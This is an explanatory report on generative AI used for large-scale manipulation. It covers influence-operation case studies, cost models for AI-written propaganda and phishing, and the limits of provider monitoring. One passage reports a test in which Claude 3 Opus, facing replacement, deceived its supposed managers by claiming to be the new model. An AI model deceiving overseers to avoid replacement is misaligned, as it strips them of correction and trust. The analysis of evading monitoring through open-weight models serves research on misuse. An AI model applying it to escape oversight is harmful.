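# Large-Scale AI-Enabled Psychological Manipulation as a Misuse Risk

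## What counts as AI-enabled manipulation

AI-enabled psychological manipulation is the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) to deceive people or exploit their weaknesses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts in Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel whose "sovereignty" index flattered Russia. Brandt reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three of the experts on the institute's website were current or former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of these members had heard of the institute.

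Constantinescu (2026) notes in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* that OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere online. Some of those articles may have been good scholarship. If so, the wrong lay in who was presenting them and why, and stating that exactly requires a few definitions.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

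*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion confronts people with incentives they cannot resist, such as an imminent threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes beliefs or actions in ways the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which works through evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works through cognitive biases, mental shortcuts or misrepresentation and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses nearly the same scheme.

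El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. A coach who explains the proven health benefits is persuading rationally. A coach who shames the client about their body is manipulating them, even if every remark about the client's weight is accurate. By extension, a coach who invents a medical study is deceiving the client, and one who threatens to hurt the client for skipping a session is coercing them. Real coaches mix these methods, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice.

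One dispute is whether manipulation must be covert. Jones and Bergen define it as covert, and say that people who look back on being manipulated cannot understand their own motives and feel "played". El-Sayed and colleagues discuss a similar definition but leave covertness out of the one they adopt, and they note that the philosopher Klenk has offered counterexamples. A coach who body-shames a client does so openly, and the client may know quite well what the coach is doing, so a strict secrecy requirement might not count this as manipulation. A definition without this requirement seems more useful for mass campaigns, since messages that stir up fear of a minority often do so openly.

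A harder dispute is whether true facts can be used to manipulate. Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line separates rational from manipulative persuasion, and give the example of selecting facts to support a case. A news feed that carried only crimes by immigrants, each accurately reported, would give regular readers a false idea of how common such crimes are. But selecting facts can't be enough to make persuasion manipulative, because every defence lawyer does it too. The deciding factor seems to be whether the audience knows it is listening to an advocate.

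*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) takes roughly this approach. It defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive attempt to sway what a chosen audience thinks, whether or not the message is true. The Burke Institute qualifies because its operators hid who they were, however good its borrowed articles were.

### Who intends the harm

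Manipulation counts as misuse when a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful end. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) loosely define malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They distinguish it from harm that neither designers nor users wanted, which was the subject of most AI safety research at the time.

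A model may also manipulate people without any user intending it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, includes a test of this. Researchers told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators were about to replace it. In its written reasoning, the model decided to be vague and then to play dumb, and it told the supposed managers that it was the new model. The researchers had supplied the goal, but no human user was trying to fool those managers. The concern behind such tests is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Manipulation could contribute to this because a system that could persuade its overseers would be harder to stop.

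AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intends. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence because their output isn't tied closely enough to the facts. Jones and Bergen call this non-strategic deception, but admit that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name. Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, can also do unintended harm. Developers tune some of these apps to hold users' attention, and some users become dependent on them or more convinced of harmful beliefs.

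The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places manipulation under malicious use, alongside criminal content, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control falls under malfunctions, and dependence on companion apps falls mostly under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy. The report warns that these categories overlap, and its section on manipulation also covers unintended effects. The categories still matter in practice, because banning an account, for instance, stops an operator but does nothing about a model that deceives its own developer. They also matter in the debate over which danger deserves more research.

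### The verdict of February 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes with fair confidence that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people without special training. In one study, conversations with AI systems shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. In another, AI-written political propaganda moved readers by about 21 points, while real covert propaganda moved them by 23.

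Such studies generally ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they receive the AI's message. The change in agreement measures persuasion of every kind, so a chatbot that uses good evidence to argue people out of a conspiracy theory could get the same score as one that uses lies to talk them into it. The experiments therefore show how persuasive a manipulator's AI might be, but not how much manipulation takes place.

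The survey is much more cautious about manipulation outside the laboratory. It calls real-world use of AI for manipulation "documented but not yet widespread", and finds little systematic evidence that it works better than human efforts. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found few signs that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is also labelled AI-generated. That figure may be too low, because it depends on someone recognising the content as AI-made. In a test described in the survey, people who had chatted for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

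Influence operations are also hard to count. Goldstein and colleagues point out that public lists include only the operations that were detected, and that operators try to avoid detection. But undetected campaigns could be as ineffective as the detected ones, and this has not been settled since February. In an October article, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Goldstein's co-author DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

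### "Weaponisation" and "large-scale"

Writers on this subject often speak of weaponising AI. Brundage and colleagues applied the verb to consumer drones used by armed groups. A year later Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described watching online communities for any interest in "weaponizing language models". In both places the word means turning an ordinary tool to hostile use rather than building a special weapon. Brundage and colleagues call AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. A system that can draft a hospital's appeal to donors can also draft a swindler's. The metaphor can mislead, though, because a message, unlike a bomb, does its damage only if a reader takes it seriously.

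"Large-scale" can also mislead, because mass deceit is much older than AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. AI may change an old trade-off between the size of a campaign and the care that goes into each message. Brundage and colleagues explain this trade-off using phishing, the use of fake messages to extract money or information. Generic phishing persuades almost nobody and is profitable only because it is cheap to send. Spear phishing, where the attacker studies one victim and tailors the message to them, succeeds more often but takes skilled labour, so an attacker cannot do it on a large scale. Software that can research victims and write the messages weakens that constraint.

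El-Sayed and colleagues observe that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long exchange, move someone in steps too small to notice. They add that no human reviews the vast number of conversations involved. These researchers worry about manipulation that gives each person individual attention, as a con artist would, but reaches a great many people.

### How the concern took shape

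In the political security section of their 2018 report, Brundage and his 25 co-authors imagined personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts, and floods of automated noise that would bury real information. Political bots at the time were much cruder. People controlled many of them manually, and the authors thought it unclear how much, if at all, bots influenced public opinion.

The worry soon affected the release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Solaiman and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, give fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media as the reasons for holding back the rest. The company also feared that the model would make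 disinformation campaigns cheaper. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

During those nine months, OpenAI's staff watched public forums for misuse. They found some discussion of it but very little actual misuse, and they attributed much of the discussion to press coverage of the first announcement. The staff recognised that this was only limited reassurance, because state agencies, the most likely to have both the means and the motive, don't plan their operations on public forums. Students had meanwhile built their own copies of GPT-2, so withholding it could only have delayed access to such a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release provoked debate and that some still recommend the method. It also notes that when Stability AI tried a similar approach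 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, someone leaked the model 12 days after the first hosted release.

Language models had improved a great deal by January 2023, when Goldstein and colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown published a study of how these models could change influence operations. They had gathered 30 experts for a workshop in 2021. They examined possible changes to the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations, a division they took from the disinformation researcher Camille François.

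- **Actors:** Cheaper text could draw more groups into propaganda, and could favour firms that produce it for hire.
- **Behaviour:** Campaigns could grow without more staff, test their messages across platforms at lower cost, and try new tactics such as one-to-one chatbots.
- **Content:** Propagandists who know little of a target's language or culture could write more convincingly, and fresh wording for every post would remove the copied text that often gives a campaign away.

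The paper called the exercise "inherently speculative", but its point about language has held up. It noted that investigators often catch false personas (invented identities that a campaign presents as real people) through a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error. The operators behind the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any wording that suggested they were Russian.

### The four steps of a campaign

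Goldstein and colleagues also list four requirements for a propagandist to use a language model: someone must have built the model, the propagandist must have access to it, the text must reach an audience, and it must affect that audience. Others can intervene at each step. This section combines the first two steps, since both concern producing messages, and adds harm as a final step, since a change of belief is not in itself a harm. In the revised sequence, a campaign has to produce messages, reach people, change their minds, and thereby cause harm.

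A manipulation campaign has to produce content, reach people, change their minds and lead some of them to do harm, and it fails if any of these steps fails. Cheaper production therefore helps an operator only as far as the later steps allow. Suppose an operator's posts reach 10,000 real people, 2% of them change their minds, and one in ten of those does something harmful as a result, which makes 20 people. If the operator then produces ten times as many posts but reaches nobody new, about 20 people still do harm. If the posts convince no one, nobody does harm as a result, however large the audience.

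"Changing minds" has a broad meaning here. Some operations try to distract people so that they never consider an awkward fact. Others stir up people who already agree. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, which depended more on getting people to turn up than on changing their views. Campaigns also need audiences of very different sizes. A fraudster can do serious harm by convincing one person with access to a company's bank account, while an operation against an election normally has to influence a great many voters.

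The Burke Institute's operators easily produced posts, profile photographs and talking-head videos in several languages, but most of the posts drew few views. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

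## What it costs to produce manipulative messages

For most of history, propagandists had to pay people to write each message. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much of this cost a language model could remove, concentrating on short social media posts. Musser knew of only one earlier public attempt to model the choice to use AI for propaganda, and it dealt mainly with faked video and audio.

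### The cost of one post

When people write every post, each one costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a worker writes in an hour. Musser estimated both figures from press reports on Russian operations, including job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency and the terms that a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z, offered an undercover reporter in 2022. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post could cost anywhere from $0.06 to $1.91. Musser sampled thousands of random combinations from these ranges, and the average cost was about $0.44 per post.

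Now suppose that a language model writes the drafts and a person approves or rejects them. A usable post then costs:

(w/(aL) + IC) / p

Here a is how many times faster a worker can check a draft than write a post, IC is the computing cost of one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. The term w/(aL) is the worker's pay for checking one draft. Dividing by p adds the cost of the drafts the worker rejects.

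If a worker earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts in that time, each post costs $0.50. If checking is five times as fast as writing, the same worker can check 50 of the model's drafts an hour, at $0.10 each. Computing adds $0.01 per draft. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each finished post costs $0.11/0.75, or about $0.15. The two methods cost the same when only 22% of the drafts are usable (0.11/0.50), so the worker could reject nearly four in five before using the model stopped saving money.

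Musser's averages are close to this example, with break-even near p = 0.25 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.51). At p = 0.75, an operator who needs ten million posts saves a little over $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments' supporters have written more posts than that. Musser estimated about 17 million posts each for actors linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia, and 15 million for Turkey, using files Twitter released on campaigns it had removed between 2018 and 2021.

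The least certain of these numbers is a. Musser had no data on propagandists checking drafts, so he took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested lines of code. Judging whether a comment sounds like an angry voter in Ohio could easily be faster or slower than reviewing code. The values of a and p also trade off, because a worker who edits heavily can make more drafts usable but reviews fewer per hour.

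Wages make up 10 of the 11 cents that each draft costs in the example. Free computing would lower the cost of a usable post from 14.7 cents to 13.3, while a worker who checked drafts twice as fast would lower it to 8. Musser varied each input in turn and found that none of the main results depended heavily on the price of computing. So as long as a person reads every draft, a cheaper model hardly helps the operator. A better model helps more because the worker discards fewer drafts, but even a perfect one could not bring the cost in this example below 11 cents.

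### When nobody checks the output

An operator who posts a model's output without having a person read it first pays only for computing and setup. If setup costs FC, the operator recovers that cost after FC/(w/L − IC) posts, where w is a human writer's hourly wage, L is the number of posts that writer produces per hour, and IC is the computing cost per post. With Musser's averages, the operator recovers a $600 setup cost after about 1,400 posts.

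Musser thought few campaigns would work this way with the models of 2023, because most need posts of consistent quality. The exception was campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of any one post hardly matters. The price of generating text was already no obstacle. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for text from GPT-4, then its best model, so a post of 40 tokens, the length Musser assumed, cost about a quarter of a cent.

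The table repeats this calculation with prices from late 2026. The prices for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from OpenAI's price list, and the price for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna comes from a vendor's blog, Yotta Labs (2026). The DeepSeek prices are the peak-hour rates in Fortune's *deepseek increases prices for ai services by multiple times* (2026). The last two columns are calculated and do not show what any operator has paid.

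| Model | Price per million output tokens | One 40-token post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | $0.0024 | $24,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $0.0020 | $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $0.0004 | $4,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $3.96 | $0.00016 | $1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $1.32 | $0.00005 | $530 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.00002 | $200 |

At Musser's average of $0.44, human writers would charge $4.4 million for the same ten million posts.

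These figures are too low for a careful operator because they leave out the model's instructions and any reasoning it does before answering. With 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 of reasoning, a post would cost nearly 6 cents from Astra and about a twentieth of a cent from Luna, or roughly $570,000 and $5,700 for ten million posts. Prices can also rise. DeepSeek's August increase more than quadrupled its peak rates, but V4-Flash still costs less than a thirtieth of a cent per post, even if it writes 200 tokens instead of 40.

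The best model costs about as much per token as the best model did in 2023, so the big change is among the cheap models. An operator who still checks every draft saves almost nothing by using one. At the wage and speeds in the earlier example, a checked post costs 13.6 cents with Astra and 13.3 cents with Luna. The savings go to operators who stop checking, and whether they can stop depends on how often the model's posts embarrass them.

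### Monitoring and open-weight models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser treats this as an added cost to the manipulation campaign. Each draft has some chance of being detected, and after each detection a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get the operation going again.

In the worked example, a ban that wastes an hour and a quarter costs the operator $6.25. The operator gains about 26 cents per draft, counting the unusable ones, so bans cancel this gain once the company catches about 4.2% of drafts. Musser's average for this break-even rate is 4% for a model with p = 0.75, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%. Below a detection rate of about 0.1%, monitoring barely changes the operator's costs.

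This assumes that the operator's only alternative is to pay writers, but the operator could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a company being able to monitor it. Suppose that 70% of the open-weight model's drafts are usable, against 75% for the monitored model. A post then costs 15.7 cents with the open-weight model and 14.7 cents with the monitored one. Monitoring can therefore add only about one cent per post before the open-weight model becomes cheaper, which happens once the company catches about one draft in 800. Over ten million posts, the difference is about $105,000, compared with the $3.5 million that the operator saves by using AI.

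Musser reports that monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign this size if the best open-weight model performed 90% as well as the monitored one. (A later passage gives $740,000 for models whose outputs are usable 75% and 70% of the time, but the paper's formula yields about $100,000 for them.) Monitoring therefore deters a cost-conscious operator only until a comparable open-weight model is available.

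Such models now exist for short persuasive text. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) produced thousands of personalised phishing emails with small open-weight models on a single graphics processor, which they valued at $2 an hour. They chose local models partly to imitate an attacker who avoids online services for secrecy, although they first gave the model that wrote the emails extra training on invented examples from GPT-4o. Much larger open-weight models are also available. The comparison site ModelCompare (2026) lists both of the DeepSeek models in the table as open-weight. The closer the open-weight model comes to the monitored one at the operator's task, the less monitoring can hinder the operator. Writing a 40-token comment is not demanding, so the monitored model may have no advantage here, even if it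 is much better at mathematics or programming.

Small campaigns are a partial exception, because running a model oneself takes some preparation. Musser estimated that an operator who spent $600 adapting an open-weight model would recover the money after roughly 130,000 posts, compared with using an equally good model whose owner caught one draft in a thousand. For smaller campaigns, the monitored model is cheaper, even with the bans. Secretly training a new model from scratch, at a cost of $4.6 million, would save money only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts, and only if nobody released a better free model in the meantime.

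Real operators are less calculating than the ones in the model. The people behind the Burke Institute used ChatGPT in 2026, although they could have downloaded a language model that OpenAI couldn't monitor. Musser anticipated this and suggested that propagandists may settle for whatever is easy to use, in which case monitoring will catch more of them than the calculations suggest. But OpenAI can only find operators who use its models, so its reports can't show how many have already switched to others.

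### A propaganda site before and after AI

Musser's figures are estimates of what operators could save. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what happened when a real operation adopted a language model. The paper examines DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site's staff copied articles from a few highly partisan sites and changed little beyond the name of the source. From then on, the site took stories largely from Fox News and Russian state media and used an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a slant.

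The researchers could date the change because nobody checked the articles very carefully before publishing them. One article published on the day of the change carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, and others ended with notes about the model's instructions, such as to take a cynical tone towards NATO. The operators had also asked the model to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

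Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. They used the busier part as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, and including those months would have made the increase look larger. Articles published after the change also covered a wider mix of subjects.

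To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets clearly increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

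This is good evidence that a working propaganda outlet could publish more with AI without becoming less persuasive. It doesn't confirm Musser's savings, because nobody outside the operation knows what it spent, and other things may have changed at the site in the same week. The site's starting point also differed from the one in Musser's model. DC Weekly had been copying articles, which costs next to nothing, so AI cannot have saved it much on writing. Instead, the site gained original wording that a search engine could not trace and the freedom to slant stories from mainstream outlets as it wanted. Musser's model leaves out such improvements in quality, and Musser acknowledges that it may therefore understate the value of AI.

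### Phishing emails

Researchers can measure more of the economics in phishing, because they can send the emails themselves and count the clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", and split them at random into four groups. The share of recipients who clicked on a link was 12% for an ordinary spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after researching each recipient online, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work first.

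The AI emails cost about four cents each. When the researchers did the same job by hand for four targets, they took 34 minutes per target and spent more than two-thirds of that time on research. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie between AI and experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective. A formatting error also exposed the full link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, these did better, with a click rate of 72%, which leaves about 5 clicks from the other 13 (38%). The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, about research posts open to any discipline, while the AI tailored each message. All the click rates may be too low. The team's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports that only 60 of the 101 participants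 showed any sign of activity after signing up.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026 on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. Their system searched the web for each email address, wrote a short profile of the person, and composed an email to match. The results were less flattering to AI:

| Type of email | Number sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
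| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

AI didn't help when everyone got the same email. It more than doubled the click rate when it tailored each one, but a security researcher who spent seven minutes per target got more than twice the click rate of the AI's tailored emails. The difference from the earlier study probably has several causes. Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, to write the emails, while Czybik and colleagues used small models and compared them with a human author who tailored every message. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all four click rates. The people with the most material about them online were the least likely to click on the AI's emails, apparently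 because the models wrote vaguer emails when given long profiles.

The AI's emails are still much cheaper than the human author's. Producing 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or less than 3 cents each. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had estimated the cost of automated spear phishing at $0.34 per attempt, compared with $0.25 for ordinary phishing. At the 2026 cost and click rate, an attacker pays about 30 cents per click. The human author's emails would cost more than a dollar per click even at a wage of $2.25 an hour, the worldwide average that Heiding and colleagues use. The trade-off between care and quantity has always limited spear phishing. AI has eased it but not removed it, and an attacker who wants one particular executive would still do better to write the email personally.

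Whether phishing is profitable depends on how many clicks lead to a successful attack and how much each success brings in. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks succeed and that each success brings in $136. Nobody has a reliable figure for the success rate, so they used the typical rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. On these assumptions, an AI-written email earns $1.72 on average. Building the system takes about $16,120 worth of an engineer's time, which the attacker recovers after 9,878 targets. Breaking even takes 2,832 targets at the highest success rate they considered, 7.9%, and 45,860 at the lowest, 0.6%.

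These results are very sensitive to the click rate. If the study's formula used the 10% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found instead of 54%, with everything else unchanged, the average email would earn only 32 cents and the attacker would need about 69,000 targets to break even. At the lowest conversion rate, the attacker would never break even. AI-written phishing therefore looks profitable for large operations. But the abstract's claim that automation raises profits by up to 50 times depends on a click rate from a few dozen volunteers and a conversion rate from ordinary shops.

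### Accounts, distribution and attention

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing. A social media campaign also needs accounts that look real, and it has to replace any that platforms remove. Musser notes that maintaining these accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, a 70% cut in the cost of writing saves only 14% overall.

The Internet Research Agency's staffing suggests that writing could be a small part of the work of an influence operation. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. Five full-time workers could write that much even at five posts an hour, the slowest rate in Musser's data. Either the count leaves out most of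 what the team wrote, or the team spent most of its time on other tasks, such as designing images and running the 470 pages, groups and accounts that carried the material.

Distribution is much cheaper by email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it costs about a cent per message, mostly to replace web domains that spam filters have started to block. Czybik and colleagues avoided being blocked in their main experiment by having the university exempt their server from its spam filter. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

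There is no similar shortcut for getting attention, and producing text at low cost may not help much. DC Weekly's most successful story was a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The story was one of just over a dozen that the operation had carefully invented. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten articles around them served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

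## How campaigns have used AI so far

Most public knowledge of how influence operations use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that used Claude. AI has rarely replaced the people involved. All five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 combined AI-generated material with human work. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said at the time that AI had not solved the operators' main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

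### What operators ask models to do

The most obvious use is drafting and translation. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write articles and rewrite real journalism for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Sometimes the agency had Claude slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic concluded that LKM was selling influence to clients, though Anthropic could not identify them. People still chose the targets and set up the sites, along with more than 300 X accounts to promote them, but few real readers responded.

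Operators also use AI to create false personas, but an invented person has no existing contacts. People connected with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, avoided this problem by imitating a real activist. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. Staff still ran the wider operation, with a committee approving material and managers reviewing it. Criminals also automate some of their conversations. A romance scam run from Cambodia used both manual prompting and automated chatbots to keep young Indonesian men talking to a fake dating agency, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

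A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator also forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, starting from the original design files. In another request, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

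Some operators use AI to fake public reactions. The Decoder reported that in 2024 they used it to write replies to their own posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who already had an audience and was criticising the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a commercial platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts, aimed at voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. One request on the platform was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. People at the company found the customers and decided whom to promote or attack.

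Campaigns have also used AI for planning. Anthropic banned three accounts that it tied to Iranian state propaganda institutions, whose staff had used Claude to draft doctrine manuals, systems of personas, databases of targets and schedules for spreading messages. One of the institutions, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, also used it to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. At another institution, in Mashhad, dozens of activists turned the security services' public reports into posts under false personas, and the operators paid to promote these posts on more than 100 Iranian channels. Anthropic estimates that the planning would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. But many manuals written by bureaucracies have little effect, and nobody has measured whether these made the propaganda more effective.

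The operator in Bangui used Claude to manage staff. Claude wrote contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia, scored their articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms but kept using them.

In another case, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator reused a single doctrine file in hundreds of sessions. The campaign had about 300 fake influencer accounts and targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The operator also used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver to the United Nations Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic inconsistently refers to testimony delivered at a live session in its list of trends, but says in its description of the case that it cannot confirm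 that any of it reached the intended audience.

The last common task is reporting to superiors, which was the main use of ChatGPT in the most far-reaching operation that OpenAI has found.

### The Russian front research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two campaigns whose operators hid behind apparently independent people and organisations. The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Some of its work also seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

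The operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through a false persona, "Mia Clark". The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It recruited local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI believes that these employees did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their original research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

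ChatGPT played a smaller part. The operators mostly used it to write progress reports for an unidentified superior. Less often, they used it to make campaign material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting falsehoods spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operators' greatest success came from impersonation, an old tactic. They reported that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as the education authority for Lima, Peru. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Second World War-era nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet, Extra, reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed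 support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The politician's reaction and the press coverage are public, but the claim that the email caused the event comes from the operators, who wanted to impress their boss. OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their reports at face value. No published data show how many people the Bandera story reached or what they thought of it.

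Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians behind the operation had used ChatGPT as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this had helped get them caught.

### The Iranian false journalists

The second campaign, Bogus Bylines, relied on AI much more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English and draft emails offering the articles to editors. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, which about a dozen outlets published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

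One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, which is an upper limit on the possible audience, since most followers never see a given article. The outlets' standards varied. NPR, citing NBC News, notes that Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. The persona posted on Daily Kos, an American site, in a community section that anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication.

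The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The same people used the same AI system for both the articles and the comments, so the main difference was the channel. The comparison is imperfect because articles and comments aren't equally interesting to read, but in OpenAI's other cases too, operations that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that depended on fake accounts. Anthropic similarly found that the operators with the widest genuine reach were backed by radio stations or state broadcasters.

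AI may have made the outlets easier to fool. Linvill thinks the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. That is a larger benefit than the Russians got from their reports. It also means that better writing can reach more people when an editor decides what gets published.

### The Breakout Scale

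Both companies rate operations on the six-level Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains the two lowest levels and the highest.

| Level | What has happened | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets; STORM-2035 |
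| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | LKM's news sites; the Malaysian platform; the MEK network; the Iranian comments |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute; the three Iranian state-aligned accounts; the Emirati operation; fake news in Bangladesh |
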